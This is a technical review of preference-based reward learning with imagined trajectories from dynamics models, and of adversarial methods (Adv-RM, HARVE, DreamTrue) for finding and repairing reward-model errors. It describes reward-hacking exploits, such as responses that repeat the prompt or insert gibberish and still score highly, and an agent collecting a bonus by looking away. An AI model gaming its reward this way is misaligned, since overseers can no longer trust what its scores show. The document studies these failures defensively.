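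A label may still be useful when the optimiser has exploited the dynamics model. In the decomposition by Timor and colleagues, a person who rates an imagined state supplies R(ŝ), the value needed to correct the reward model's error at that state, whether or not the actions would really lead there. For example, if an optimiser exploits the dynamics model to put a car on the grass in an impossible way, the trajectory can still reveal that the reward model gives high reward for being on grass.

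Labels do not affect R(s) − R(ŝ), the loss from reaching a state other than the one predicted. Suppose an operator watches an imagined reactor run in which production rises and the pressure stays on target, and marks it as good. The label is correct for what the operator saw, but the same valve movements could push the pressure past its limit in the real plant. More labels would not help, because the reward model is already right about the imagined states. If the deployed agent plans with the same dynamics model, it can find the same plan and carry it out.

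Retraining on corrected plans requires executing whatever the optimiser proposes, which query synthesis is supposed to avoid, so its disappointing results matter little here. Adversarial training is more promising for query synthesis, but it smooths the dynamics model only near the recorded data. If the recordings contain no collisions, the model will not learn from small shifts to the data that walls are solid.

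Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour are harder to use in query synthesis than in planning. A planner can stay close to its recordings as long as it performs well, but a query has to leave them to reach situations that nobody has labelled. When the recordings are of careful behaviour, an accident looks as unfamiliar as a physically impossible event, so a strong penalty would exclude both.

One could still measure the model-simulator gap for queries directly by running some of them in the real environment and comparing the outcomes with those the model predicted. Choosing queries that look harmless would not ensure that they are safe to run, because a plan that exploits the dynamics model can also look harmless.

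## Preference queries drawn from uncertain learned models

Unlike a single dynamics network, an ensemble gives some indication of when its predictions are wrong, because networks trained on the same recordings tend to make different predictions where the recordings are sparse. An algorithm that chooses queries can ignore this uncertainty, avoid it or seek it out. Researchers have tried all three with queries in which a person compares two trajectories.

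### Queries from a planner's discarded plans

MoP-RL, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, uses a single dynamics network and does not measure the network's uncertainty. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method and discards nearly all the trajectories it simulates, some of which MoP-RL reuses as queries. At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some trajectories from every round of planning, then queries the pairs with the highest information gain, the score Bıyık and colleagues used for driving.

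The last round contains the trajectories that the reward model rates highest, so false positives are likely to appear there. The earlier rounds add variety, which helps avoid pairs that are too similar to compare.

The researchers compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns from real rollouts without a dynamics model, on a maze task and a task in which a robot arm scratches an itch.

| Task | Questions | PEBBLE | MoP-RL | Real trajectories for MoP-RL's dynamics model |
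|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | 100% success after 200 rollouts | 100% after 30 | 1,000 |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0% after 3,300 | 25% after 800 | 2,000 |
| Itch scratching | 80 | Reward of −46.1 after 100 | −26.9 after 8 | 2,500 |

MoP-RL also taught a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, with a dynamics model trained on 5,000 trajectories.

A few poor demonstrations improved the results further. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and ran it in the dynamics model with increasing amounts of random noise. They then trained the reward model to prefer the less noisy trajectories, without needing human answers. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL solved the coordinate maze after 18 rollouts, and ten demonstrations raised its success rate in the image maze to 68.8%.

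The rollout counts exclude the data used to train the dynamics model. PEBBLE also explores before its first preference query, but for only 150 trajectories in the coordinate maze. With both included, and assuming trajectories of similar length, MoP-RL used 1,030 trajectories there and PEBBLE used 350. MoP-RL needed less real experience in total only in the image maze. Its advantage elsewhere depends on reusing the dynamics model for several people. In the coordinate maze, its total would fall below PEBBLE's with the sixth person, if PEBBLE could also reuse its exploration data.

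Random actions explored too little to collect adequate dynamics data in every task except the coordinate maze, so the researchers trained an agent to seek out unfamiliar states. They acknowledge that a program gave all the preference answers and made no mistakes. It skipped pairs that were too close to call, which a person would have had to puzzle over.

MoP-RL asks for preferences over imagined trajectories, which can reduce real interaction. The robot still acts in the real world between queries, guided by an unfinished reward model and a bonus for unfamiliar states.

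### Sim-OPRL: certain dynamics, uncertain reward

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study settings where the agent can't interact with its environment. A hospital, for example, can't experiment on patients. It has records of past treatments, but they contain no rewards. Its doctors can, however, say which of two courses of treatment they prefer. The method they propose for this setting is called Sim-OPRL.

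1. Train five dynamics networks on different random samples of the recordings. For each state and action, the dynamics uncertainty u_T is the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, multiplied by the highest possible return.
2. Train five reward networks on the answers so far.
3. For each reward network R̂ᵢ, find the policy that maximises R̂ᵢ − λ_T·u_T in the learned dynamics.
4. Roll out these policies in the learned dynamics. Pick two trajectories, from different policies, for which the reward networks disagree most about which one the person would prefer.
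5. Ask the person, add the answer to the data, and repeat from step 2 until the questions run out.
6. Train the final policy to maximise R̂ − λ_R·u_R − λ_T·u_T, where R̂ is the average predicted reward and u_R is the disagreement about it.

Each policy from step 3 would be the best available if its reward network were right, so the policies form a set of plausibly optimal ones. If all five networks lead to the same policy, their disagreements make no difference to what the agent does, so there is little point in asking about them. The concept of value of information is based on the same idea.

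Sim-OPRL favours high reward uncertainty when choosing preference queries and penalises it when learning the final policy. It penalises dynamics uncertainty in both steps, because preference answers can reduce uncertainty about the reward but not about the dynamics.

Sim-OPRL trains whole policies in the dynamics model by reinforcement learning, or by linear programming when the problem is small enough. Unlike ReQueST, it does not backpropagate predicted reward to a sequence of actions.

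### A guarantee that depends on coverage

Pace and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's true return falls short of the best possible by at most

H · R_max · C_T · √(c₁ · ℓ_T / N_o) + 2κ · √(c₂ · ℓ_R / N_p)

Here H is the length of an episode, R_max is the highest possible return, N_o is the number of recorded transitions and N_p is the number of questions. The terms ℓ_T and ℓ_R grow with the complexity of the models and the confidence required. κ is large if big differences in reward hardly affect the person's choices, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

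C_T measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all the dynamics models considered, of a model's error along the best policy's trajectories to its error on the recordings. C_T is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state and action to how often the recordings do. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, this bound is at least 20. If the recordings lack the situation, the bound is infinite and the guarantee may be vacuous.

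Asking more questions reduces only the term of the bound that contains N_p. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 100 and a shortfall of 20 is acceptable. If errors in the dynamics account for 15, the reward model can contribute at most 5, and reducing its contribution to 5 takes about four times as many questions as reducing it to 10. If errors in the dynamics account for all 20, no number of questions is enough.

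For queries drawn from recorded trajectories, the corresponding bound multiplies the reward part by an additional coverage coefficient, which can be very large. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor because its queries are about policies that might be optimal.

The proof assumes that the models can represent the true dynamics and the true reward, that training finds the best fit, and that people choose according to the preference formula. It also requires uncertainty ranges whose width nobody can calculate in practice. The experiments use penalty weights set by hand.

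### Imagined against recorded questions

The table shows how many questions each method needed to get within 20 points of the best possible return, averaged over six runs. The recorded-data method's questions covered the pairs on which its reward networks disagreed most. The last column is for a method that could roll out its policies in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | With real interaction |
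|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The five-state example shows how imagined queries can help even when every step in them comes from the recorded data. All the recorded trajectories pass through a harmful state, so comparing them reveals little about how bad it is. Sim-OPRL can combine recorded steps into a trajectory that avoids this state, which a person then compares with one that doesn't.

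Sim-OPRL's advantage looks smaller when the number of queries is fixed. After 30 queries on Half-cheetah with random recordings, it scored 49 and the recorded-data method scored 47. With recordings from much better policies, the scores were 80 and 72, and the 95% confidence intervals still overlapped. To save computation, the recorded-data method chose each query from only 45 pairs. Sim-OPRL simulated ten trajectories from each of five policies, which gives up to 1,000 pairs. Some of its advantage may come from this larger choice.

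Removing the dynamics penalty from the queries or from the final policy lowered performance, as did choosing two plausibly optimal policies without checking whether the reward networks disagreed about them. These tests used only the five-state example, and in every task a program with access to the true reward answered all the questions. The researchers note that doctors could judge synthetic patients where access to real records is restricted, but they did not test this with doctors.

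### UBP2: acting where the models are uncertain

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, published in June 2026, reward uncertainty about the dynamics instead of penalising it. Their agent starts with no recordings and learns everything by acting. It has ensembles of reward networks, dynamics networks and value networks, which estimate the return beyond the planner's horizon. For each plan of H steps it computes

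Σₜ γᵗ (μ_r + λ_r·σ_r + λ_d·σ_d) + γᴴ (μ_q + λ_q·σ_q), for t from 0 to H − 1

where μ_r is the average predicted reward, μ_q is the average predicted value at the end of the plan, and the σ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. The weights λ adjust themselves during training. A cross-entropy planner looks 7 or 11 steps ahead for the plan with the highest score, and the robot replans after every action. Once the questions run out, a learned policy takes over.

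The queries compare ten-step segments of the robot's actual behaviour, so people never judge an impossible trajectory. Each reward network gives a probability that the person will prefer segment A, and UBP2 asks about the pairs with the highest mean plus standard deviation of these probabilities. Oddly, this score can be higher when the predicted answer is almost certain than when the predictions differ widely. If two networks predict 90% and 10%, it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, but if both predict 99%, it is 0.99. The score still worked better on the harder tasks than choosing by disagreement or by entropy. This may be because questions about confident predictions catch false positives, much as reward-maximising queries do, but the experiments don't test this.

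The theoretical result concerns regret, the gap between the best policy's return and the agent's, added up over N episodes. With high probability it grows no faster than

H³ · √N · (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) + e

where Γ_d and Γ_r measure how much there is to learn about the dynamics and the reward from roughly that many episodes, and e is the accumulated error of the value estimates. If the dynamics and reward are smooth enough and e grows more slowly than N, the average regret per episode approaches zero. The proof assumes perfect planning and well-calibrated Gaussian processes in place of the ensembles, and Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make explicit the errors that come from learning a reward through preferences. The bound offers little comfort about safety either, because an agent could break something expensive in its first episode and still satisfy it.

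The UBP2 experiments used ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and a program answered 500 to 10,000 questions per task. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final skill.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
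| Without its way of choosing questions | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Two methods without a dynamics model averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. Removing the reward bonus made almost no difference, while removing the dynamics bonus lowered performance by more than six points, so much of the benefit of UBP2's exploration seems to come from learning the environment's dynamics. On camera images, UBP2 beat the methods without a dynamics model at making a simulated figure walk, but lost to one of them at making Half-cheetah run.

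Executing the plans exposes errors in the dynamics model, but it loses the safety of imagined queries because UBP2 is designed to send the robot where the model can't predict the outcome.

### Trajectories from a language model

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write trajectories instead of searching for them. Before training, the language model breaks a task into steps and writes code for each one, which is run from different starting positions to produce varied attempts. Later, when one trajectory is clearly preferred to another, the language model makes the preferred one slightly worse by changing a key moment, for example by delaying the gripper. An extra training loss pushes the predicted rewards of the original and edited trajectories apart at the edited steps and keeps them equal elsewhere, which helps the reward model learn which moment mattered.

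On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT outperformed other methods that rely on language or vision models for feedback. In tests on two of these tasks, leaving out the coded attempts slowed early learning, and leaving out the edits lowered final performance. Models also provide the preferences, so the results don't show how people would judge the trajectories.

The edits leave most of the trajectory unchanged. A gripper that closes late might miss the object in reality, but the later states in the edited trajectory would still show the object in the air. PRIMT smooths the neighbouring steps, which removes sudden jumps but doesn't correct the consequences of the edit.

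### Three routes for a warehouse robot

A made-up case shows how the rules differ. Each candidate query compares a warehouse robot's familiar route with one of three alternatives. There are two reward networks, and the dynamics uncertainty is in the same units as reward.

| Route | Return, network 1 | Return, network 2 | Dynamics uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: along the main aisle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
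| A: through the packing area | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: down a wet ramp | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| C: down the ramp and past people loading a lorry | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Route A has high reward uncertainty and low dynamics uncertainty, route B has the reverse, and route C has high uncertainty in both. The next table applies the methods' rules with all penalty and bonus weights set to 1 and no value term. For UBP2, the reward uncertainty is the standard deviation of the two returns.

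| Route | Information gain (bits), as in MoP-RL | Penalised return in Sim-OPRL (network 1; network 2) | Planning score in UBP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | – | 3; **3** | 3 |
| A | 0.47 | **4.5**; 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.2; −0.2 | 8.2 |
| C | **0.61** | 1.5; −3.5 | **9.5** |

MoP-RL selects C for its query because the reward networks disagree about it most. ReQueST's uncertainty-maximising queries would favour C for the same reason. MoP-RL does not consider whether the robot would stay upright on the ramp.

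In Sim-OPRL, the person compares A with the familiar route. After the penalty, A scores highest under network 1 and the familiar route scores highest under network 2, so these are the two plausibly optimal choices.

UBP2 sends the robot down route C and can collect preferences about it only afterwards. Without the reward bonus, B would score 8 and C would score 7, so the robot would try B instead.

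PRIMT's language model writes its trajectories without using these numbers. PRIMT then chooses among the finished trajectories by reward uncertainty, so it would pick C if all three were available.

For an agent that will avoid the ramp anyway, A is clearly the best question, because the answer determines which way the robot goes and the imagined trajectory is probably accurate. C might involve a smooth descent that could never happen, and the answer would not change this agent's behaviour.

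### When the failure lies outside the data

Pessimism can lead to the wrong choice even when the reward is known exactly. In an example from Pace and colleagues, action A leads to a good outcome 80% of the time and action B 40% of the time. The dynamics model estimates 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points for A and 10 for B. A pessimistic agent assumes the lowest probability in each range, which is 10% for A and 40% for B, so it picks B.

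High uncertainty doesn't always mean danger. When Nabail and colleagues penalised uncertainty while testing their trained agents, success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. They apparently also replaced the learned policy with a planner, so the penalty may not have caused the whole drop.

A greater concern for finding errors in a reward model is that the pessimistic search never produces queries about some of them. Suppose the ramp in the example is an emergency exit that robots must keep clear. Both reward networks then have a false positive on route B, but the penalty of 4 prevents Sim-OPRL from querying it. This does no harm as long as the penalty also keeps the robot off the ramp.

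But suppose someone later records robots driving on the ramp and retrains the dynamics model, reducing the uncertainty to 0.5. The average return for B after the dynamics penalty rises from 0 to 3.5, and unless the penalty for reward uncertainty is also large, B now scores higher than the familiar route. The robot then takes B, even though the reward model is no worse than before. Another round of questions after the retraining would have shown B to the person, because network 2 would now favour it. A reward model trained on pessimistic queries therefore needs checking again whenever the dynamics model improves.

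The penalty can also be close to zero where the dynamics networks are wrong. If all five predict that the robot will pass through a wall, u_T is close to zero there, and neither the queries nor the final policy avoids the error.

Even when the networks disagree, the penalty protects the agent only if it has a familiar alternative. A patient may arrive in a condition unlike any in the hospital's records, so every treatment carries a similar penalty. The agent's choice then depends on the reward model's predictions for situations no doctor has judged.

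## What a label on a synthesised trajectory can and cannot reveal

The main claim for reward-maximising queries is that they find reward hacking before anyone deploys an agent. Reddy and colleagues base this claim for ReQueST on the navigation map, where labelling reduced the reward model's false positive rate to a low level. They measured the rate as the share of neutral and unsafe states that the model classified as good, using a fixed set of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories. But an optimiser doesn't draw its states from such a set. A false positive rate of 0.1% over a million possible states still leaves a thousand false positives, any one of which the optimiser could exploit.

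For a query to prevent reward hacking, four premises have to hold:

1. The query search finds the errors that the deployed agent would find.
2. The trajectory can really occur.
3. The person labels it correctly.
4. Retraining removes the error without creating others.

Each of these can fail. Some failures only waste a label, but others make a team more confident than it should be.

### Searching where the agent will search

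In Car Racing, the query optimiser and the agent searched in much the same way, since both used Adam over 50 imagined steps in the same dynamics model. In navigation, a query was a single transition, while the agent planned 500 steps ahead. In the apple arena of Rahtz and colleagues, gradients produced the queries, but the agent chose among random plans. Only the agent's search included the hand-written bonus, which the agent could collect by looking away from an apple.

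One remedy that takes little extra work is to use the agent's own planner as another source of queries. It would plan in the dynamics model with all the bonuses and penalties it will have in deployment, and people would watch the plans it picks. Anyone watching the clip could have reported the looking-away trick, even though a reward label could not have removed it.

It is less clear how much it matters if the two searches find different errors. Language models provide useful evidence because they need no dynamics model, so any response a search produces can certainly occur.

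Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for chatbot responses that a reward model overrates. They train a language model by reinforcement learning to write such responses. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a response y to a prompt x, the attacking model earns

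R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Any response below this threshold earns less than every response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from R₂ counts far more than a high score from R₁.

With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 under both reward models gets a total of 1 − 10 = −9. One that scores 0.5 under the target and −2 under the second model gets 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, if it clears the threshold. The search in GEM, the method for rearranging objects, also subtracts another reward model's score, but with a weight of only 0.2.

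No person checks these responses before training. Adv-RM keeps a response if it clears the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. It then pairs the response with an ordinary one that the target scored above average, and labels the ordinary one as better. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences and trains a new reward model on the whole set.

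This assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it so strongly. Bukharin and colleagues checked the assumption in a synthetic test, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. R₁ − λR₂ correlated with quality at −0.70 among the attacker's responses, but at only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Extreme disagreement can therefore substitute for a label, but mild disagreement barely predicts quality.

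Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Adv-RM can miss errors shared by all the reward models. The objective steers the search away from these errors. If both reward models badly overrate a response and give it a score of 3, the attacker receives a reward of 3 − 30 = −27 and learns to avoid writing it. A person who labelled responses with high predicted reward could still catch such an error.

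People judged responses only in the final evaluation. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The table shows how often the target preferred a response that the judge considered worse. The over-trained policy is a language model trained against the target for three times the duration that gave the best performance. It is the closest thing here to a deployed agent that hacks its reward.

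| Reward model attacked | Over-trained policy, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM found many errors that ordinary training seldom reached. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. By contrast, the over-trained policy in the synthetic test mostly wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

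Even so, language models trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In the synthetic test, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. A label can therefore help if it changes the reward model's predictions in the places where the agent will go, even if the query doesn't match the agent's eventual exploit.

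Ordinary training can also directly test whether an agent would find an error. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies this test to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It trains a small language model on competition mathematics and tracks the predicted reward and the share of correct answers. If the reward rises without a matching rise in accuracy, the language model has found errors in the reward model without being directed to them.

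A reward model may still have errors when a search finds none. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, which shows only that the reward model resisted that attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses until a reward model scored them above the preferred ones. They allowed up to 512 steps, with 256 candidate edits per step, and found that smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. A gradient search that stops at a local optimum may also miss errors.

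### A wall that the dynamics model omits

The earlier example of an agent on a line shows what happens when a trajectory can't occur. The reward model predicts s/2 at every position s, so its reward-maximising query visits positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, although the true reward is 0 beyond position 2. Suppose there is a solid wall at 2.5, and the dynamics model omits it because no recording shows the agent hitting it.

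The optimiser produces the same query as before, and the person gives 0 at positions 3 and 4. The agent can never reach either position, because the same four actions would really take it to 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5.

These labels are still useful. Before retraining, the agent would move to the wall, where the predicted reward is 1.25 and the true reward is 0. Suppose the retrained model's predicted reward falls in a straight line from 1 at position 2 to 0 at position 3. The prediction at position 2.5 is still 0.5 too high, but the highest predicted reward is now at position 2. The agent stops there and earns 3.5, the most it can get.

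A reward model that scores single states can learn from a state regardless of how the optimiser reached it, as it did from the impossible jumps across the navigation map. This is the best reply to the objection that synthesised trajectories may be impossible, but it is weaker when the reward depends on the route, for example on whether a robot knocked something over on its way.

Now suppose the wall is at 1.5 instead, and earlier labels have completely corrected the reward model. The best imagined path visits 1, 2, 2 and 2, for a predicted return of 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. The person agrees with all of these rewards. In reality, the wall stops the agent during its second action, so it visits 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 and earns 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75.

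No label can reveal this fault, because the reward model is right. The person is judging how good it is to be at position 2, which the agent will never reach.

The shortfall is harmless in this version, since 2.75 is the most any agent could earn with the wall at 1.5. But suppose hitting the wall subtracts 5 from the reward. The plan then earns −2.25, while stopping at 1.4 would have earned 2.6. The person would label a collision as bad, but the dynamics model never predicts one. Each further query the person approves will make the team more confident in a plan that ends in a collision.

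The table gives the right response to each outcome, assuming that the person's label is correct.

| Can it happen? | Do label and prediction agree? | Example | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 with no wall | The reward model has an error within the agent's reach | Retrain the reward model and search again |
| Yes | Yes | 1, 2, 2, 2 with no wall | The reward model is right about this trajectory | Keep the label and query something else |
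| No | No | 1, 2, 3, 4 with a wall at 2.5 | The reward model has an error, which may be out of reach | Retrain the reward model and repair the dynamics model |
| No | Yes | 1, 2, 2, 2 with a wall at 1.5 | The reward model is right about something that won't happen | Repair the dynamics model before an agent plans with it |

The label shows only whether the reward model's prediction matches the person's judgement. The path 1, 2, 2, 2 looks the same on the screen with or without a real wall at 1.5, so the team needs another way to find out whether the path can happen.

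### Checking the dynamics

The easiest check is to train several dynamics networks and flag the queries on which they disagree. Pessimistic methods such as Sim-OPRL steer their search away from these queries, but flagging them still lets the person label them and correct the reward model. Neither approach helps if all the networks omit the wall, just as Adv-RM fails when its two reward models share an error.

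Replaying the query's actions in a simulator gives a much clearer answer, because it measures the gap between the dynamics model and the simulator for that query. On the line, two actions are enough to reveal a gap, since the model predicts position 2 and the agent stops at 1.5. A learned dynamics model is still useful to someone with an accurate simulator, because the simulator may be slow or provide no gradients. The search can then use the learned model for its thousands of rollouts and run only the finished query in the simulator.

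Without a simulator, a team can replay queries in a safe setting, perhaps with a slow robot and padded obstacles. The setting has to preserve whatever the dynamics model might have got wrong. The error would show up with a foam wall at 1.5 but not in an empty room.

People can also label the dynamics model's own mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, did this for a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, so models trained on them tend to predict success even when the actions should fail. For example, the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. Their procedure has five steps:

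1. Take a recorded movement, change the gripper's final position, and calculate joint movements that would take it there.
2. Generate a video of what would follow. No real video exists for comparison.
3. Have a person mark defects in the robot, in the objects (such as one that vanishes or duplicates itself), and in how they interact.
4. Train a vision-language model on these marks to predict the probability of each kind of defect.
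5. Train the video model further by reinforcement learning to reduce these probabilities. For unaltered movements, also reward it for matching the real video.

The annotations cover 44,900 videos from DreamTrue and seven other models. For the final test, three annotators judged predictions for 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made each prediction. A video counted as defective if at least two annotators found a defect.

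| Video model | Object defects | Interaction defects |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue before the extra training | 31.88% | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after it | 3.12% | 6.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0, the best of four other models | 3.75% | 7.50% |

The improvement from the extra training is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for interaction defects is 41% to 56% before the training and 3% to 11% after. But DreamTrue's lead over GE-Sim 2.0 is two videos out of 160.

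A predicted video without visible defects can still show the wrong outcome. To test this, Li and colleagues ran four robot policies in a simulator for 240 episodes in total and had DreamTrue predict a video from each episode's actions. Annotators judged that 97 of the videos showed success, but 12 of those came from episodes that had failed in the simulator. A person labelling these 12 videos for a reward model would have marked them as good, because the videos did show success.

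Ctrl-World, the only other model in this test, showed 109 successes, of which 26 were false. DreamTrue is clearly more accurate, but it differs from Ctrl-World in many ways, and Li and colleagues do not report the same test for DreamTrue before its extra training. So the comparison can't establish how much the defect labels contributed to its accuracy.

Defect labels can only identify visible errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the view is limited or blocked, their method may generate and even reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong. An annotator would notice an agent gliding through a wall in the picture, but would miss the error if the video model had left the wall out.

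The vision-language model that supplies the reward is also imperfect, matching the human label for interaction defects on 83% of held-out clips. Optimising a video model against this reward creates another opportunity for reward hacking, since the video model could learn to produce defective videos that still score highly. The blind human evaluation is good evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale.

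### When the label is wrong

The wall example assumes that the person judges the imagined states correctly. Reddy and colleagues guaranteed this by using a program with access to the true reward. They doubt the assumption would hold for very long or complicated tasks, such as managing a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a user may be unable to tell whether the agent is doing well. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour.

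Replacing people with a language model can make labels less reliable even for short texts. Human judges found that 83% of Adv-RM's attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B had succeeded, but the figure was 24% when Llama 405B was the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can fool the judge as well as the target reward model. They also counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses, which may explain part of the gap.

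Language-model judges also erred in the other direction. Attacks on the Skywork model that replaced words with synonyms succeeded in 20% of cases according to people, but in 56% according to DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. Using DeepSeek-R1's verdicts as labels would have trained the reward model to penalise many harmless changes of wording.

Human judges disagree too. In the DreamTrue evaluation, two annotators gave the same answer about interaction defects for 87% of videos on average. That is good agreement for a difficult visual task, but most of the labels used in training came from a single annotator, so some of them are bound to be wrong. Having a second annotator label a sample of the queries would at least show how often this happens.

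Many serious errors are easy for a human labeller to judge once they have been found. People can see that a response is gibberish or that a car is on the grass without special training. The optimiser does the difficult part, which is finding such examples among all the possible ones.

Some synthesised queries will still be unreadable. If contractors could label these frames "cannot tell", instead of drawing a 0 as they did in the apple arena, the team could decide how the planner should treat such frames, perhaps allowing them in open ground but forbidding them near a cliff. A high proportion of "cannot tell" labels would also be an early warning that the dynamics model isn't good enough for the questions, but it wouldn't help detect clear, convincing pictures of something impossible.

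### Retraining without creating new errors

A correct label on a possible trajectory helps only if retraining improves the reward model as a whole. In the Adv-RM experiments, retraining raised the reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.3 to 84.0. The model improved on difficult chat questions (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7), but got slightly worse on ordinary chat (97.2 to 96.1) and safety (85.4 to 85.1). These losses are small and may be noise, but they aren't visible in the average alone.

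Final performance was best with around 1,000 adversarial examples and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the examples were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds of attack and repair worked best, and took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The same trade-off may apply to ReQueST. When training and test conditions matched, labels on synthesised behaviour had no advantage over labels on real trajectories in the digit and navigation tasks, but they did have an advantage in Car Racing. It is sensible to mix the two kinds of label, and to check each retrained reward model on ordinary behaviour as well as on the latest errors.

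Repairing one kind of error may leave others uncorrected. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to resist spelling changes, gradient-guided word swaps, small shifts in the network's representation of words, and inserted irrelevant sentences. Resistance to one type of attack often failed to carry over to another. Combining the training methods gave stronger protection, and language models trained against the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues also point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not test the repaired reward models against standard attacks like these.

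Most of this training needs no new human labels. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a response should not raise its score, so the training can penalise any increase. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar shortcut for reasoning. A generator alters correct steps to make them wrong, and the reward model has to detect the errors. Whether a step is valid has a definite answer, which determines whether the generator or the reward model won the round. Few of the judgements that ReQueST asks people to make have such an answer.

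*HARVE* (2026) repairs reward models without retraining them. It starts from a test set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a matching one that games the reward, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. All eight reward models in the study were tested on these pairs, and there were severe failures on some types. The repair works on the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as w · h, where h is the network's internal description of the response and w is a list of weights. If hacked responses differ from good ones along a single direction u of length 1, the repair replaces w with

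w′ = w − (w · u)u

so that moving h along u no longer changes the score. HARVE does this for several directions at once. The obvious danger is that the same directions also carry information about real quality, but *HARVE* reports that the edited models kept their general ability and resisted hacking better than models repaired by further training.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair carry a further risk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other, they can settle on shared errors. It recommends keeping the competition between them rigorous or anchoring the process with preference data from outside the loop. ReQueST adds such data with every round of human labels. Adv-RM collects no new human preferences after the start, so an error shared by both of its reward models can persist through any number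 of rounds.
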